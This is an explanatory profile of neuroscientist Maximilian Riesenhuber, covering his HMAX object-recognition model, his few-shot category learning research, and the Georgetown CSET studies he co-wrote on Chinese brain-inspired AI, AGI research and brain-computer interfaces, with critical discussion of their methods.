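# Maximilian Riesenhuber on China's brain-inspired AI research and paths to AGI

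## Riesenhuber's career and his part in the CSET studies

Maximilian Riesenhuber is a neuroscientist at Georgetown University in Washington, DC, who builds computer models of how the brain recognizes objects. Since 2023 he has also co-written three policy studies of Chinese research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds most human cognitive skills. All three were published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown. He and his co-authors argue that China is pursuing several routes to AGI at once, some of them modeled on the brain, while Western companies have bet heavily on one, the large language model. They want the United States to follow Chinese research much more closely.

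### Career and laboratory

Riesenhuber earned a master's degree in physics from the University of Frankfurt in 1995 and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000. In 1999, he and his MIT adviser, Tomaso Poggio, published HMAX, a model of how the visual cortex recognizes an object despite changes in its position and size. He is now a professor of neuroscience at Georgetown's medical center and co-director of its Center for Neuroengineering, according to Georgetown University's *MaxLab Home*. *Technology Review* named him to its TR100 list of innovators aged 35 or younger, and the National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award.

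His laboratory studies object recognition to understand how brains produce intelligent behavior. Recognition is a hard computational problem because the same face or car casts a different image on the eye every time it moves. The brain has to ignore much of this variation while still telling apart things that look almost alike. The laboratory combines computer models with data from human volunteers, including their behavior, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where in the brain activity occurs, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals at the scalp. Most of the work concerns vision, but hearing and touch pose similar problems, and Riesenhuber's group expects to find similar solutions there. Georgetown University's *Maximilian Riesenhuber, PhD* lists the laboratory's current projects, which include multitasking, speech delivered as vibrations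 on the skin, and "neuromorphic" learning, which means machine learning patterned on neurons.

Riesenhuber has two applications in mind: better AI and "augmented cognition", the use of combined brain-machine systems to support or extend human abilities. He holds that engineered systems for recognizing images and speech still lag far behind people in robustness, flexibility and the ability to learn from few examples. This statement is undated, and it is broader than anything one laboratory could establish. His funders have included the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and its research agency DARPA, and industry.

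This background qualifies Riesenhuber to judge the quality of technical papers on brain-like computing, a skill that China analysts seldom have. It also gives him a stake in the 2025 study, which he co-wrote, because his field would stand to benefit from the government support it recommends for alternatives to large language models. His stake doesn't justify dismissing the recommendation, but it is a reason to examine the evidence for it separately.

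He most recently spoke for himself about AI in Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026), where he and the study's first author, Patrick Cox, describe training people to sort morphed images of cars into two categories. The volunteers practiced with a phone game for five to ten weeks and completed more than 30,000 trials. Brain scans showed that sorting at first engaged the prefrontal cortex, which handles deliberate control and can typically manage only one task at a time. After weeks of practice, the sorting had moved to an area in the temporal cortex, which connected directly to the brain's output areas. The more completely the task had moved, the better people could do a second task at the same time.

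Riesenhuber suggests that this transfer helps explain how people build new skills on earlier ones. Once a learned skill has moved out of the prefrontal cortex, it could serve as a building block for the next one. He says current AI models lack this capability, but the experiment tested only people, so the comparison is his expert opinion, not a finding. The National Science Foundation and the Army Research Laboratory were among the experiment's funders.

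### CSET and the authorship of the studies

CSET has been based at Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service since the center was founded in January 2019. It studies the security implications of emerging technologies, mainly AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, and writes for policymakers. Three of its staff are Riesenhuber's regular co-authors. William Hannas, the lead analyst, was formerly the Central Intelligence Agency's senior expert for China open-source analysis, which draws conclusions from published papers, official notices and other public material. He has also written a book on East Asian writing systems, knowledge that is useful here because many different Chinese names become identical when journals print them in Roman letters. Huey-Meei Chang is CSET's senior specialist on Chinese science and technology and edited the book *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence*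 with Hannas. Daniel Chou is a data scientist.

The four wrote *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which CSET published in 2023. It uses Chinese scientific papers to test whether the country's scientists are working toward AGI. *Newsweek* covered the study that September.

A larger team of eight, partly from King's College London, then published *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) in March 2024. Brain-computer interfaces are direct links between a brain and a computer that bypass speech, touch and the other senses. In January 2025, the original four published *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study of what Chinese scientists think is wrong with the dominant approach to AI.

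Riesenhuber's own contribution is clearest in the 2024 study. He and Jennifer Wang, a neurotechnology adviser to government research programs, are named as its two subject-matter experts. They independently judged which papers were relevant, and each wrote a separate assessment that appears in the study. Riesenhuber's is about three pages long and is the only part of the three studies written under his name alone. In it he calls the control of drones by scalp electrodes a gimmick for now, but he expects rapid progress in devices placed inside the skull.

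The 2023 and 2025 studies also relied on a subject-matter expert to vet papers, but neither names the expert. Riesenhuber is the obvious candidate because he is the only neuroscientist on either byline. The arguments in both texts belong to all four authors jointly, so quoting a sentence about Chinese strategy, for example, as his personal view would be a mistake. Hannas has tended to be the one who speaks to the press. He gave *WIRED* his analysis when it reported on Chinese brain-computer interfaces, according to CSET's *China has a controversial plan for brain computer interfaces*.

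Several related reports are not by Riesenhuber. The one most easily mistaken for his work is *China's Advanced AI Research* (July 2022), by Hannas, Chang, Chou and Brian Fleeger. It surveyed Chinese institutions working on broadly capable AI. A footnote announces the 2023 study as a sequel in preparation, and the later studies draw on the 2022 report's data and vocabulary.

An earlier report, *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, September 2020), described China's program to combine AI with neuroscience; Wang was its scientific co-author. The series continued without Riesenhuber after the January 2025 study. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025) examined a citywide AI project. In December 2025, the same three and Valentin Weber wrote CSET's *China's Embodied AI*, about AI that learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment, for example through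 a robot.

### What the studies mean by AGI, large language models and brain-inspired AI

The studies use different names for their subject. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected the term "artificial general intelligence" because they thought it had become associated with consciousness, emotion and morality, and that anyone looking only for a humanlike machine might overlook Chinese work with other aims. They preferred "general AI", meaning software that can function in novel circumstances with greater autonomy, whether or not it resembles a human mind. They also pointed out that the standard Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", so it does not refer to humanlike "general intelligence". The 2023 study nevertheless uses "AGI" throughout. In 2025 Hannas and colleagues returned to "general artificial intelligence", or GAI, and defined it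 as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills across many tasks, including planning, reasoning, continual learning and creativity.

For most purposes AGI and GAI name the same goal, and translators use both for the Chinese phrase. But the 2022 definition is noticeably looser than the 2025 one. "China is pursuing general AI" can mean that Chinese laboratories want more broadly capable software, or that they are trying to match people at most of what they do. It takes less evidence to show the first than the second.

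A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Its parameters, typically billions to trillions of them, are the strengths of the connections between the network's simple units. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train the network to predict the next token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Over many repetitions, the network learns patterns in which tokens occur together. It can then write by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on human judgments of its answers, so that it follows instructions or works through problems in steps. Google engineers introduced the transformer, the design behind these models, in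 2017. Many current models also handle images, video and sound.

"Brain-inspired AI" is the loosest of the three terms. Researchers look to the human brain because it weighs about three pounds, runs on some 25 watts, and learns many different tasks without the repetition and expense that machine learning requires. But it is hard to decide what counts as taking inspiration from it. The 2022 report distinguishes three senses of the term, which the 2020 report had already set out with illustrations.

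Inspiration *by design*, the strict sense, means writing accurate mathematical descriptions of real brain processes and running them on a computer to reproduce the behavior. Spiking neural networks are an example. Their units send brief pulses, as living neurons do, and the timing of the pulses carries information, whereas each unit in an ordinary artificial network passes a number to other units. Zeng Yi, who directs a laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, is building a platform for general AI on spiking networks.

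An algorithm is *de facto* brain-inspired if it imitates a cognitive skill, regardless of whether it works the way the brain does. A program that learns to pick out an object from its background would qualify, even if its method had nothing in common with the visual cortex. Hannas and colleagues called this "weak" brain-inspired AI in 2020 and reserved "strong" for the modeling of actual neural processes.

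Inspiration *by default* covers everything else. The reasoning is that intelligence first arose in biological brains, so any attempt to produce it in a machine is brain-inspired. An ordinary neural network qualifies because its connection weights are loosely analogous to the links between neurons.

Riesenhuber's own models of visual cortex best fit the category of AI that is brain-inspired by design. Large language models fit it much less well. In the 2023 study, he and his co-authors class these models as "cognitive AI", which aims directly at human cognitive skills and may borrow from neuroscience but does not have to. When they gathered papers for the study, however, they included research that was brain-inspired only de facto. This was reasonable for a study of work leading toward AGI, but it means that the totals do not measure how many Chinese scientists are copying the brain.

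### The 2017 plan

All of these studies start from the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan", which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released on July 20, 2017. The plan aims to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it names three fields of research that could lead to general AI: conventional machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. The 2023 study adds that the plan describes brain-inspired AI as a valuable path toward general AI. Brain-inspired research in China had begun at least three years before the central government recognized AI as a separate discipline.

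The 2024 study also traces the goal of "merging" human and machine intelligence to the plan. It says people in China understand this partly as a metaphor for close cooperation between humans and computers, but also literally, as building AI that reproduces features of human cognition until the distinction between the two disappears.

The CSET authors return most often to the phrase "first-mover advantage". The plan's second sentence, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), refers to building "China’s first-mover advantage in the development of AI" and speeding the country's rise as a power in science and technology. Read on its own, the phrase is ordinary industrial-policy language for entering a field early and profiting from the lead.

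The 2022 report goes further, arguing that AI may come to produce better versions of itself, in which case the leading country would pull steadily away from the rest. It presents this as an implication of the phrase, but the implication depends on a forecast about self-improving AI that the sentence containing the phrase does not make. The forecast makes the plan look more alarming, because competitors can often make up an early lead in an ordinary industry but might not be able to make up one that keeps growing. Much of the urgency in the CSET authors' call to watch Chinese laboratories comes from that possibility.

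## How his models recognize objects and learn from few examples

The two models of Riesenhuber's that matter most for his views on AI are HMAX, from 1999, and a 2021 simulation that shows how a network that has already learned many categories can learn a new one from a few pictures. Computer vision researchers have since moved on to other models.

### Telling objects apart wherever they appear

The inferotemporal cortex is the last purely visual area on the monkey brain's recognition pathway. Some of its cells respond strongly to a face but hardly at all to other objects. Such a cell has to keep responding when its preferred face moves or comes closer, but not respond to a similar face.

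In a study published in 1995, Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues measured how far this tolerance goes. They trained monkeys to recognize objects that looked like bent paperclips, always shown at one position and one size, and recorded from cells in the monkeys' brains. Some cells came to respond to a single view of a single paperclip. These cells kept responding when the paperclip appeared somewhere else or at another size, although the monkeys had never seen it that way. Riesenhuber and Poggio built HMAX to explain how cells could have this tolerance without practice at every position and size.

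### The layers of HMAX

The model passes a 160-by-160-pixel grayscale image up through five layers. The S layers, named after the "simple" cells of the visual cortex, make responses more selective, while the C layers, named after the "complex" cells, make them more tolerant.

1. S1 units detect short edges or bars at one of four angles. Each unit multiplies the pixels in its small patch of the image by a set of weights and adds up the results. This weighted sum is a template match: the closer the patch is to the pattern in the weights, the larger the sum.
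2. C1 units each collect the outputs of S1 units that have the same preferred angle but different positions and sizes. They pass on only the largest.
3. S2 units combine C1 outputs into more complicated features, such as two bars at different angles in the same place. With two inputs *a* and *b*, the response is exp(−[(*a* − 1)² + (*b* − 1)²]/2), which peaks at 1 when both inputs are at full strength. If both are 0.9, the response is 0.99. If one of them drops to 0.1, it is 0.66.
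4. C2 units take the maximum again, now over the whole image and all sizes. What remains is how strongly each feature appears, but not where.
5. View-tuned units compare the pattern of C2 activity with a stored pattern from one view of one object. An exact match gives a response of 1, and less similar patterns give less.

In the original model, only the view-tuned units learn, and they do it in one step by storing the C2 pattern for a single picture. They need no training on other positions and sizes because the layers below have already removed most of that variation.

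The model's main new idea was its use of a maximum. Suppose three S1 units respond to vertical bars at three neighboring spots. One image has a vertical bar at the first spot, and the units respond with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Another image has no vertical bar, only slanted clutter that excites all three units a little, and they respond with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. A C1 unit that summed these inputs would respond with 1.1 to both images. A C1 unit that takes the maximum responds with 0.9 to the bar and 0.4 to the clutter, so its response distinguishes the two.

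Summing also handles changes in size poorly. A larger object excites more inputs, so the total rises even if each input tolerates changes in size. The maximum barely changes because it depends only on the best match.

Riesenhuber and Poggio took the idea of using a maximum partly from computer vision. Programs at the time searched for a face by sliding a window over the image and testing its contents at every position and scale. Taking a maximum does much the same job locally and all at once, so the brain doesn't have to move a window. They thought neurons most likely compute the maximum by inhibiting their neighbors, so that the strongest signal dominates.

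### How well the model matched the brain

To test the model, Riesenhuber and Poggio stored one view of each of 21 paperclips in a separate view-tuned unit. They then turned, resized and shifted each paperclip. An altered view counted as recognized only if it excited the paperclip's unit more than any of 60 other paperclips did. Without this comparison, a unit that responded to everything would seem to recognize its paperclip in every altered view.

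They ran a basic version with ten features in the C2 layer and a richer version with 256. In the richer version, each view-tuned unit used the 40 features that responded most strongly to its paperclip. The table gives the average range over which recognition held.

| | Monkey cells | HMAX, 10 features | HMAX, 256 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in depth | 42° | 30.9° | 36.2° |
| Size | about 2 octaves | 2.1 octaves | 1.9 octaves |
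| Position | about 4° | 4.6° | 4.4° |

An octave is a doubling, so 2.1 octaves means the largest recognizable paperclip was a little over four times the size of the smallest. Position is measured in degrees of visual angle, and the paperclips spanned about two degrees. The richer version was meant to handle clutter. When a second paperclip shared the image, the basic model recognized the right one in 40 percent of cases, and the richer model did so in 90 percent.

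The rotation figures are the hardest to compare. The monkeys had seen each paperclip rock back and forth by 15 degrees during training, so 42 degrees probably overstates what a cell can do from a single view. Serre and Riesenhuber (2004), in *Realistic Modeling of Simple and Complex Cell Tuning in the HMAX Model*, put the monkey figure at 29 degrees, slightly below the model's. Rotation is also a different problem from movement, because turning an object in depth changes its features in ways that depend on its three-dimensional shape. Pooling over positions does not compensate for those changes. To recognize an object from all sides, the model needs units tuned to several stored views, which then feed into a further unit.

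Riesenhuber and Poggio chose the model's parameters to fit the monkey recordings, so the close match on size and position is weaker evidence than it looks. Riesenhuber's laboratory acknowledges on a Georgetown University page about HMAX that the match is "not an independent prediction". The test still showed that a simple hierarchy of biologically plausible steps can be as selective and as tolerant as real cells, which was not obvious beforehand.

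Findings that weren't used to set the model's parameters are stronger evidence for it. In one simulation, Riesenhuber and Poggio cut each unit's preferred image into tiles and shuffled them. The model's responses fell steeply as the tiles got smaller, although a model that discards the positions of features might be expected to confuse the shuffled image with the original. It had so many overlapping features that any shuffle destroyed some of them. Riesenhuber and Poggio learned only after making this prediction that monkey cells had behaved similarly in an experiment.

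Serre and Riesenhuber recount that by 2004, physiologists had found neurons that compute something like a maximum, both in an intermediate visual area of monkeys called V4 and in the primary visual cortex of cats. Riesenhuber co-authored the cat study. When the researchers presented two bars at once, one that a complex cell preferred and one that it did not, the cell responded much as it did to the preferred bar alone.

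Serre and Riesenhuber found that the original S1 units, in the model's first layers, responded to far too wide a range of angles. Their responses stayed above half strength over 97 degrees, compared with a median of 34 degrees in one set of monkey recordings. Serre and Riesenhuber replaced the filters with more realistic ones, adjusted the pooling, and reduced the range to 44 degrees. When they repeated the paperclip test, the new version tolerated 34 degrees of rotation, compared with 33 for the old one, and tolerated changes in size at least as well.

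That result supports the general scheme. But if quite different lower layers give nearly the same behavior at the top, matching the top is weak evidence that the lower layers are right. Serre and Riesenhuber called their settings for the S2 layer somewhat arbitrary, because nobody had described the corresponding brain cells precisely enough.

Fixed features are another simplification, and later versions of HMAX learn some of their features from images. The McGovern Institute's *How visual learning happens in the brain* (2026) describes research at MIT and York University in Toronto in which learning to identify a new object subtly reshaped visual processing. So the brain's features aren't strictly fixed in adulthood, though a fixed set may still be a fair approximation if the changes are subtle.

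### Relatives of HMAX

The basic scheme is much older than HMAX. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and described simple cells, which respond to a bar at one angle in one place, and complex cells, which respond to the same bar anywhere within a larger area. In 1962 they proposed that each complex cell collects the outputs of several neighboring simple cells. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 stacked this arrangement into many layers and could recognize a pattern after it had shifted position. HMAX takes its S and C notation from Fukushima. Riesenhuber and Poggio added the maximum and a numerical comparison with recordings from real cells.

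Convolutional networks, the main tool of computer vision in the 2010s, belong to the same family. They apply the same filter at every position in an image, so they can detect a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place, and they build complex features from simple ones over many layers. Many also pool by taking a maximum. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) traces the line from the Neocognitron through LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, to the deep networks that succeeded in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

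HMAX and convolutional networks have common roots, but the networks did not develop from HMAX. Training adjusts the filters in every layer of a convolutional network, whereas Riesenhuber and Poggio set HMAX's filters by hand. The shared history lends some support to the policy argument that brain-inspired methods produce breakthroughs, although the 2012 success also required a great deal of labeled data. Researchers now use HMAX mainly as a point of comparison. *Improving VisNet for Object Recognition* (2025), for instance, uses it as a baseline for newer brain-inspired designs.

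### Learning a new category from a few pictures

HMAX can store a view of a paperclip after one look, but to recognize car wheels in general, it must ignore the differences between individual wheels. In *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples in Computational Models*, Rule and Riesenhuber (2021) tested whether categories that a network has already learned can make a new one easier to learn. Joshua Rule compares the idea to describing a platypus by its resemblance to a duck, a beaver and a sea otter.

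They used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, and trained it on 2,401,763 photographs in 2,000 categories, or about 1,200 per category. Training ran through the whole collection roughly 133 times. They then chose 100 new categories. Some of these resembled old ones, such as "car wheel", since the network had already been trained on bicycle wheels, steering wheels and wheelchairs.

For every photograph in the new categories, Rule and Riesenhuber recorded the network's activity at four depths. The deepest layer, just before the final decision, had 2,000 values, one for each category the network was trained to recognize. They called these values "conceptual" features. A car wheel might score high on bicycle wheel and wheelchair and low on fence or bugle, and that profile can identify car wheels even though the network has no category for them. The other three sets of features came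 from earlier layers and captured visual patterns that many categories share.

They trained simple classifiers on each set of features. Each classifier answered one yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows a car wheel. They trained 14,000 classifiers per feature set, one for each combination of 100 categories, seven training-set sizes and 20 random draws of the photographs.

They scored the classifiers by d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a classifier separates two categories, here car wheels and everything else. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of car wheels the classifier accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of other things it accepts, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing scores 0, and a classifier that accepts 84 percent of car wheels and 16 percent of everything else scores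 about 2. Accepting more things doesn't by itself improve the score, because it raises both rates.

The conceptual features clearly outperformed the next-deepest set at every training size from 2 to 32 positive examples, each with an equal number of negatives, and the deeper of any two sets did better overall. With 64 positive and 64 negative photographs, the lead in d′ shrank to 0.041 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074). For a classifier with a d′ of about 2, that difference is roughly half a percentage point of accuracy. The same analysis with HMAX gave a similar pattern but lower scores.

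With only one positive and one negative example, the classifiers generally did poorly. People can sometimes learn a new concept from so few examples, but in experiments that test this, the negative example is usually related and familiar, which makes the contrast informative. Rule and Riesenhuber picked their negative examples at random. They suggest that better-chosen ones might help, but leave this for later work.

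Other researchers had already shown that a network's intermediate features can be reused for new tasks. Riesenhuber and Rule's new step was to reuse whole categories. In the Georgetown University Medical Center's *Tweaking AI Software to Function Like a Human Brain Improves Computer's Learning* (2021), Riesenhuber says the method works "in a way that we think mirrors what the brain is doing". He and Rule link the conceptual layer to the anterior temporal lobe, where other studies have found representations of concepts. The "we think" is needed because their own study had no human volunteers or brain recordings. It compared layers of one network with each other, so it can't show how far that network was from human performance.

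The system learned a new category from two pictures, but only after training on 2.4 million others. That is fair, since a person also brings years of visual experience to a new object. Still, the system needs fewer examples only in the last step, when it learns the new category, and this advantage is probably smallest for categories that look unlike anything in its training.

### Whether machines still lag behind people

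The laboratory's 2026 multitasking experiment is relevant to how people reuse earlier learning. By the first brain scans, the volunteers had practiced for roughly four hours, or about 6,000 trials, according to Lehigh University, where the study's first author now works. Only the much longer training that followed produced the category-selective area in the temporal lobe, Georgetown University reports. If such areas are the brain's building blocks for new concepts, the building blocks themselves require extensive training.

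The second task in that experiment was to keep track of colored disks at the edge of the screen. A more direct test of the 2021 idea would be to see whether the volunteers could now learn another category of car from fewer pictures. On his Georgetown University Center for Neuroengineering profile, Riesenhuber describes a newer focus on how the senses interact with one another and with movement, for instance in speech.

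The same profile repeats his claim that machines "still lag far behind" people. The most thorough comparison of the two on learning from few examples, now a few years old, is Lee and DiCarlo's *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023). They had people learn to tell apart pairs of unfamiliar computer-generated objects, with feedback after each picture. They gave the same tasks to 2,408 models, each of which put a simple learning rule on top of a fixed layer from a network trained on ImageNet. The 2021 study had a similar design but did not test people.

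After seeing one picture and getting feedback, people were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Over the first five trials they beat every one of the 2,408 models, but by the end of the 100 trials many models had caught up with or overtaken them. Across all trials, the best model averaged 88 percent and people averaged 82, although five individuals reliably beat that model. Lee and DiCarlo also found that models built on deeper layers learned more like people, while the choice of learning rule made almost no difference. This fits Rule and Riesenhuber's finding that what a network has already learned matters most when examples are few.

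In a separate test, people and models saw a single picture of each object and then altered versions of it. The models that had most resembled people in the first experiment did worse than people on pictures with blur, visual noise, missing pixels or changes of size. So in 2023 there was good evidence for Riesenhuber's claim about few examples, and some for his claim about robustness, at least for networks of this type. Zhou, Feinman and Lake reached a similar but milder conclusion in 2024, that neural networks were getting better at learning from few examples but typically needed more data and more task-specific training than people.

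That gap has since narrowed. In 2026, researchers at NYU Langone reported a neural network with a separate module for prior information, which helped it recognize incoming images. Like the 2021 system, it needed a lot of training before it could learn quickly. After that training, it learned from single examples about as well as people, and better than leading AI models without such a module. Eric Oermann, one of the senior authors, said no earlier tool had done this.

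"Far behind" is therefore too sweeping a description of machine vision today. With enough examples, machines had already matched average human performance on Lee and DiCarlo's task in 2023, and at least one system has now done so with a single example on the task its designers studied. None of these studies tested the large multimodal models of late 2026, which can classify a picture from a few labeled examples in a prompt, without retraining. Testing Riesenhuber's claim now requires comparing those models with people on truly unfamiliar objects.

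## How the studies tracked Chinese research and why they call for monitoring

Riesenhuber's co-authors were tracking Chinese laboratories before he joined them. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues described five ways in which someone might, in principle, build general AI:

1. Write algorithms that imitate intelligent human behavior. Most machine learning belongs here.
2. Copy the structure of the human brain and expect intelligence to follow.
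3. Run algorithms fast enough to repeat the optimization that natural selection carried out over evolutionary history.
4. Stop treating human intelligence as the standard and accept any software that can achieve a wide range of goals.
5. Connect brains to computers so that the two together achieve human goals.

They looked for Chinese work in the three fields they had drawn from China's 2017 plan. They profiled about 30 organizations, from the technology companies Baidu and Alibaba to university laboratories, and chose them by professional standing, publications and stated aims.

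### A prototype warning system

This list was the starting point for a "watchboard", a database of people, institutions and projects that would alert analysts to new developments. Software would regularly search journals, news and the web for 100 to 200 keywords in Chinese and English. Analysts would also have a list of warning signs, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, suspicious purchases, or a prominent researcher who stops appearing in public. Hannas and colleagues called these lists a first attempt, because nobody agrees on what general AI is or how to measure progress toward it.

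They described one success and one failure from the early work. The success was at Xiamen University, which had disappeared from an outside survey of AGI projects in 2017. Searches in 2021 found a revived AI institute there, new papers on AGI, and 93 papers co-written with the technology company Tencent. Hannas and colleagues admitted that they had not found a "hot" AGI program, but thought this was probably "a distinction without a difference". This standard is generous, because the watchboard will seldom be wrong if related research counts as a success even when the program itself isn't found.

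Hannas and colleagues were slow to recognize Wuhan's importance, although the evidence was public and some of it was in their files. They hadn't noticed that Wuhan University's School of Information Management published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other institution in the country. They had seen two government grants to scientists at another Wuhan university, worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, in a field where the average grant was under $120,000, but they set them aside as outliers. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing center in the city in May 2021, and recognized Wuhan's importance only after further announcements. The delay supports their claim that the work needs permanent staff, but it also shows that analysts can misread data they already have.

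### How the authors assembled 850 papers

For the 2023 study, Riesenhuber and his co-authors moved from studying Chinese scientists' announcements to studying their publications. They listed problems that machine learning handled poorly and brain research might help solve, and sorted them into twelve categories. Six were mainly about cognitive skills: memory, perception, awareness, learning from few examples or by imitation, planning and imagination, and "sensemaking", which covers reasoning and common sense. The other six were brain-inspired AI, emotion recognition, embodiment, brainlike hardware, generative models, and human-in-the-loop applications.

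They wrote Chinese and English search terms for each category and ran them through CSET's collection of scholarly databases, the internet, and CNKI, a private Chinese service that collects journals. This produced about 500 documents. To find more, they needed to decide whose other work was worth looking up, and for this CSET's authors used a points system:

- A paper earned 2 points if the study's subject-matter expert judged it significant.
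- It earned 1 point for each of four other criteria: a journal in the top half of the rankings, national-level funding, citations in the top half, and downloads in the top half. They adjusted citations and downloads for the year of publication.
- Papers with 3 or more points passed.

A paper that has the expert's approval and many downloads but meets no other criterion scores 2 + 1 = 3 and passes. An approved paper that meets none of the other four criteria scores 2 and fails. A paper the expert did not approve can still pass with a good journal, a national grant and many citations, which add up to 3. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four lesser criteria, 15 are enough to pass with the expert's approval and only 5 without it.

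So the expert had great influence but could not veto a paper. Three of the four lesser criteria also favor papers that are already prominent, so the rule is better at finding established groups than obscure ones. About a third of the papers passed. Searches on their authors' names found about 130 more, and 506 remained after the study team removed irrelevant work.

They then searched by subject codes, funding codes, lists of related papers, AI institutes' websites, and the names of leading scientists from earlier CSET research. Chinese scientists' papers in English were the hardest to handle. The team couldn't work out the Chinese characters for the romanized names of 30 percent of the first authors on these papers. After several more rounds of removing irrelevant work, 850 papers remained, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

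### The four findings

The authors' main conclusion is that China is actively researching general AI. They found papers in all twelve categories, and 105 papers fell into more than one. Another 61 discussed AGI itself without addressing any of the specific problems.

They also concluded that the research draws on a broad pool of talent. The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors. The team recorded three or occasionally four per paper, favoring the first, corresponding and last authors, and collected about 1,760 Chinese names. Only 245 of these appeared on two or more papers, and 32 on five or more. Since about 86 percent appeared just once, the count doesn't show that many researchers are devoted to this work.

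The third finding is that the work is concentrated in Beijing. The authors said that five institutions there "account for 587, or 70 percent" of the papers:

| Beijing institution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) Institute of Automation | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the CAS | 104 |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | 39 |
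| Sum | 587 |

The sum is correct, and 587 is 69 percent of 850. But a paper by scientists from Peking and Tsinghua appears in both rows, and one scientist can list two employers. Xu Bo, for example, directs the Institute of Automation and is a dean at the University of the CAS. The study covers 370 Chinese institutions with an average of 3.9 papers each, which makes about 1,440 pairings of a paper with an institution. That is 1.7 institutions per paper, which suggests that such overlap is common. The five Beijing institutions have 41 percent of the pairings. The share of papers with at least one author from the five must be below 69 percent, but the published totals don't show how far below. Beijing's lead is still clear, since the next institution, Zhejiang University, has 61 papers.

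The authors also found that foreign scientists contribute to the research but don't drive it. The United States appears on 66 papers, the United Kingdom on 18, and Australia and Singapore on 11 each. The total for all ten foreign locations is 122, or at most 14 percent of the corpus. The University of California, Los Angeles, stands out with 28 listings because Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, ran a research center there for 18 years.

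This probably understates foreign influence. The team skipped most middle authors, so it could have missed foreign collaborators among them. Affiliations also don't show where people trained, and the team writes that most Chinese scientists active in the field have worked or will work abroad.

### What the corpus can support

The team searched for papers relevant to AGI and found 850. That shows the research exists, and their claim that it is "genuine" is reasonable. But it doesn't show how large a part of Chinese AI the research makes up, because the team discarded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and surveillance. They say the corpus doesn't represent Chinese AI research in general.

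There is also no comparison country. The same searches would presumably turn up many American papers on memory, reasoning and learning from few examples, so the 850 papers can't show that China is ahead, or even unusual. Scientists also study these subjects for reasons other than building AGI. A better method of learning from few examples, for instance, is useful for reading medical scans. The 61 papers on AGI itself are more direct evidence of intent, but they are only 7 percent of the total.

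Some of the corroboration is also circular, because the authors used the names of scientists from earlier research as search terms and searched the websites of AI institutes. They note that their most prolific scientists had already appeared in CSET's earlier research, and that 17 of 20 organizations from the 2022 list appear in the corpus, with an average of 25.2 papers each. They take this as support for both studies.

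The authors give several caveats. Countries don't publish all their strategic research. The team had no full-text access to Chinese theses, which, judging by their titles, may be more relevant than the journal articles, and it lacked the resources to check every bibliography. Outsiders can inspect the 850 papers but can't reproduce the expert's decisions about what to include. Modeling human cognition also may not be the quickest or most likely way to AGI.

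Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly how much China spends on alternatives to large language models. He estimated that they may receive 30 to 40 percent of the Chinese government's AGI spending, based on the number of funding items he had seen in official documents. This estimate is rough because one item can be worth many times another.

### Brain-computer interfaces

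In the 2024 study, two experts, Riesenhuber and Jennifer Wang, vetted the papers independently, which fixed one weakness of the previous study. A search on "brain-computer interface" for 2020 to 2022 returned 1,562 papers with Chinese affiliations. The two looked for research with current or potential use in enhancing cognition beyond restoring lost function, and agreed on 106 papers. Hannas and colleagues added 35 papers from other sources, then followed co-authors and citations until they had 709. A final review reduced this to 663 papers, and they added 114 patents.

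Tianjin University led with 95 papers, counted by first author. About 84 percent of the papers listed only Chinese institutions, and the United States was the most frequent foreign partner, on 50 papers. The study had a better outside check than the 2023 one. Of 15 working scientists who had won a Chinese award for research on these interfaces, 13 had papers in the collection, and the experts had not used the award in their selection.

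Most of the research used electrodes on the scalp, which are cheap and need no surgery but pick up a blurred signal. In his signed assessment, Riesenhuber wrote that such devices already provide enough information to detect attention, fatigue or mood, and he was struck by the number of papers on emotion. He also pointed to Chinese work on every stage of developing devices that sit inside the skull, from electrode materials to wireless transmission. He thought it "highly likely" that minimally invasive devices with high data rates would arrive soon.

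The authors judged China's scalp-based research comparable to that of other scientifically advanced countries, and its implant research close to the global standard. These are informed opinions, but as in 2023, there was no matching set of American papers to test them against.

### The argument for monitoring

The studies' case for monitoring has four premises: China is seriously pursuing AGI, other countries would be seriously harmed if they noticed a breakthrough late, public sources can give useful warning, and the United States isn't collecting this information in enough detail. If all four are true, the U.S. government should fund a permanent team to collect it.

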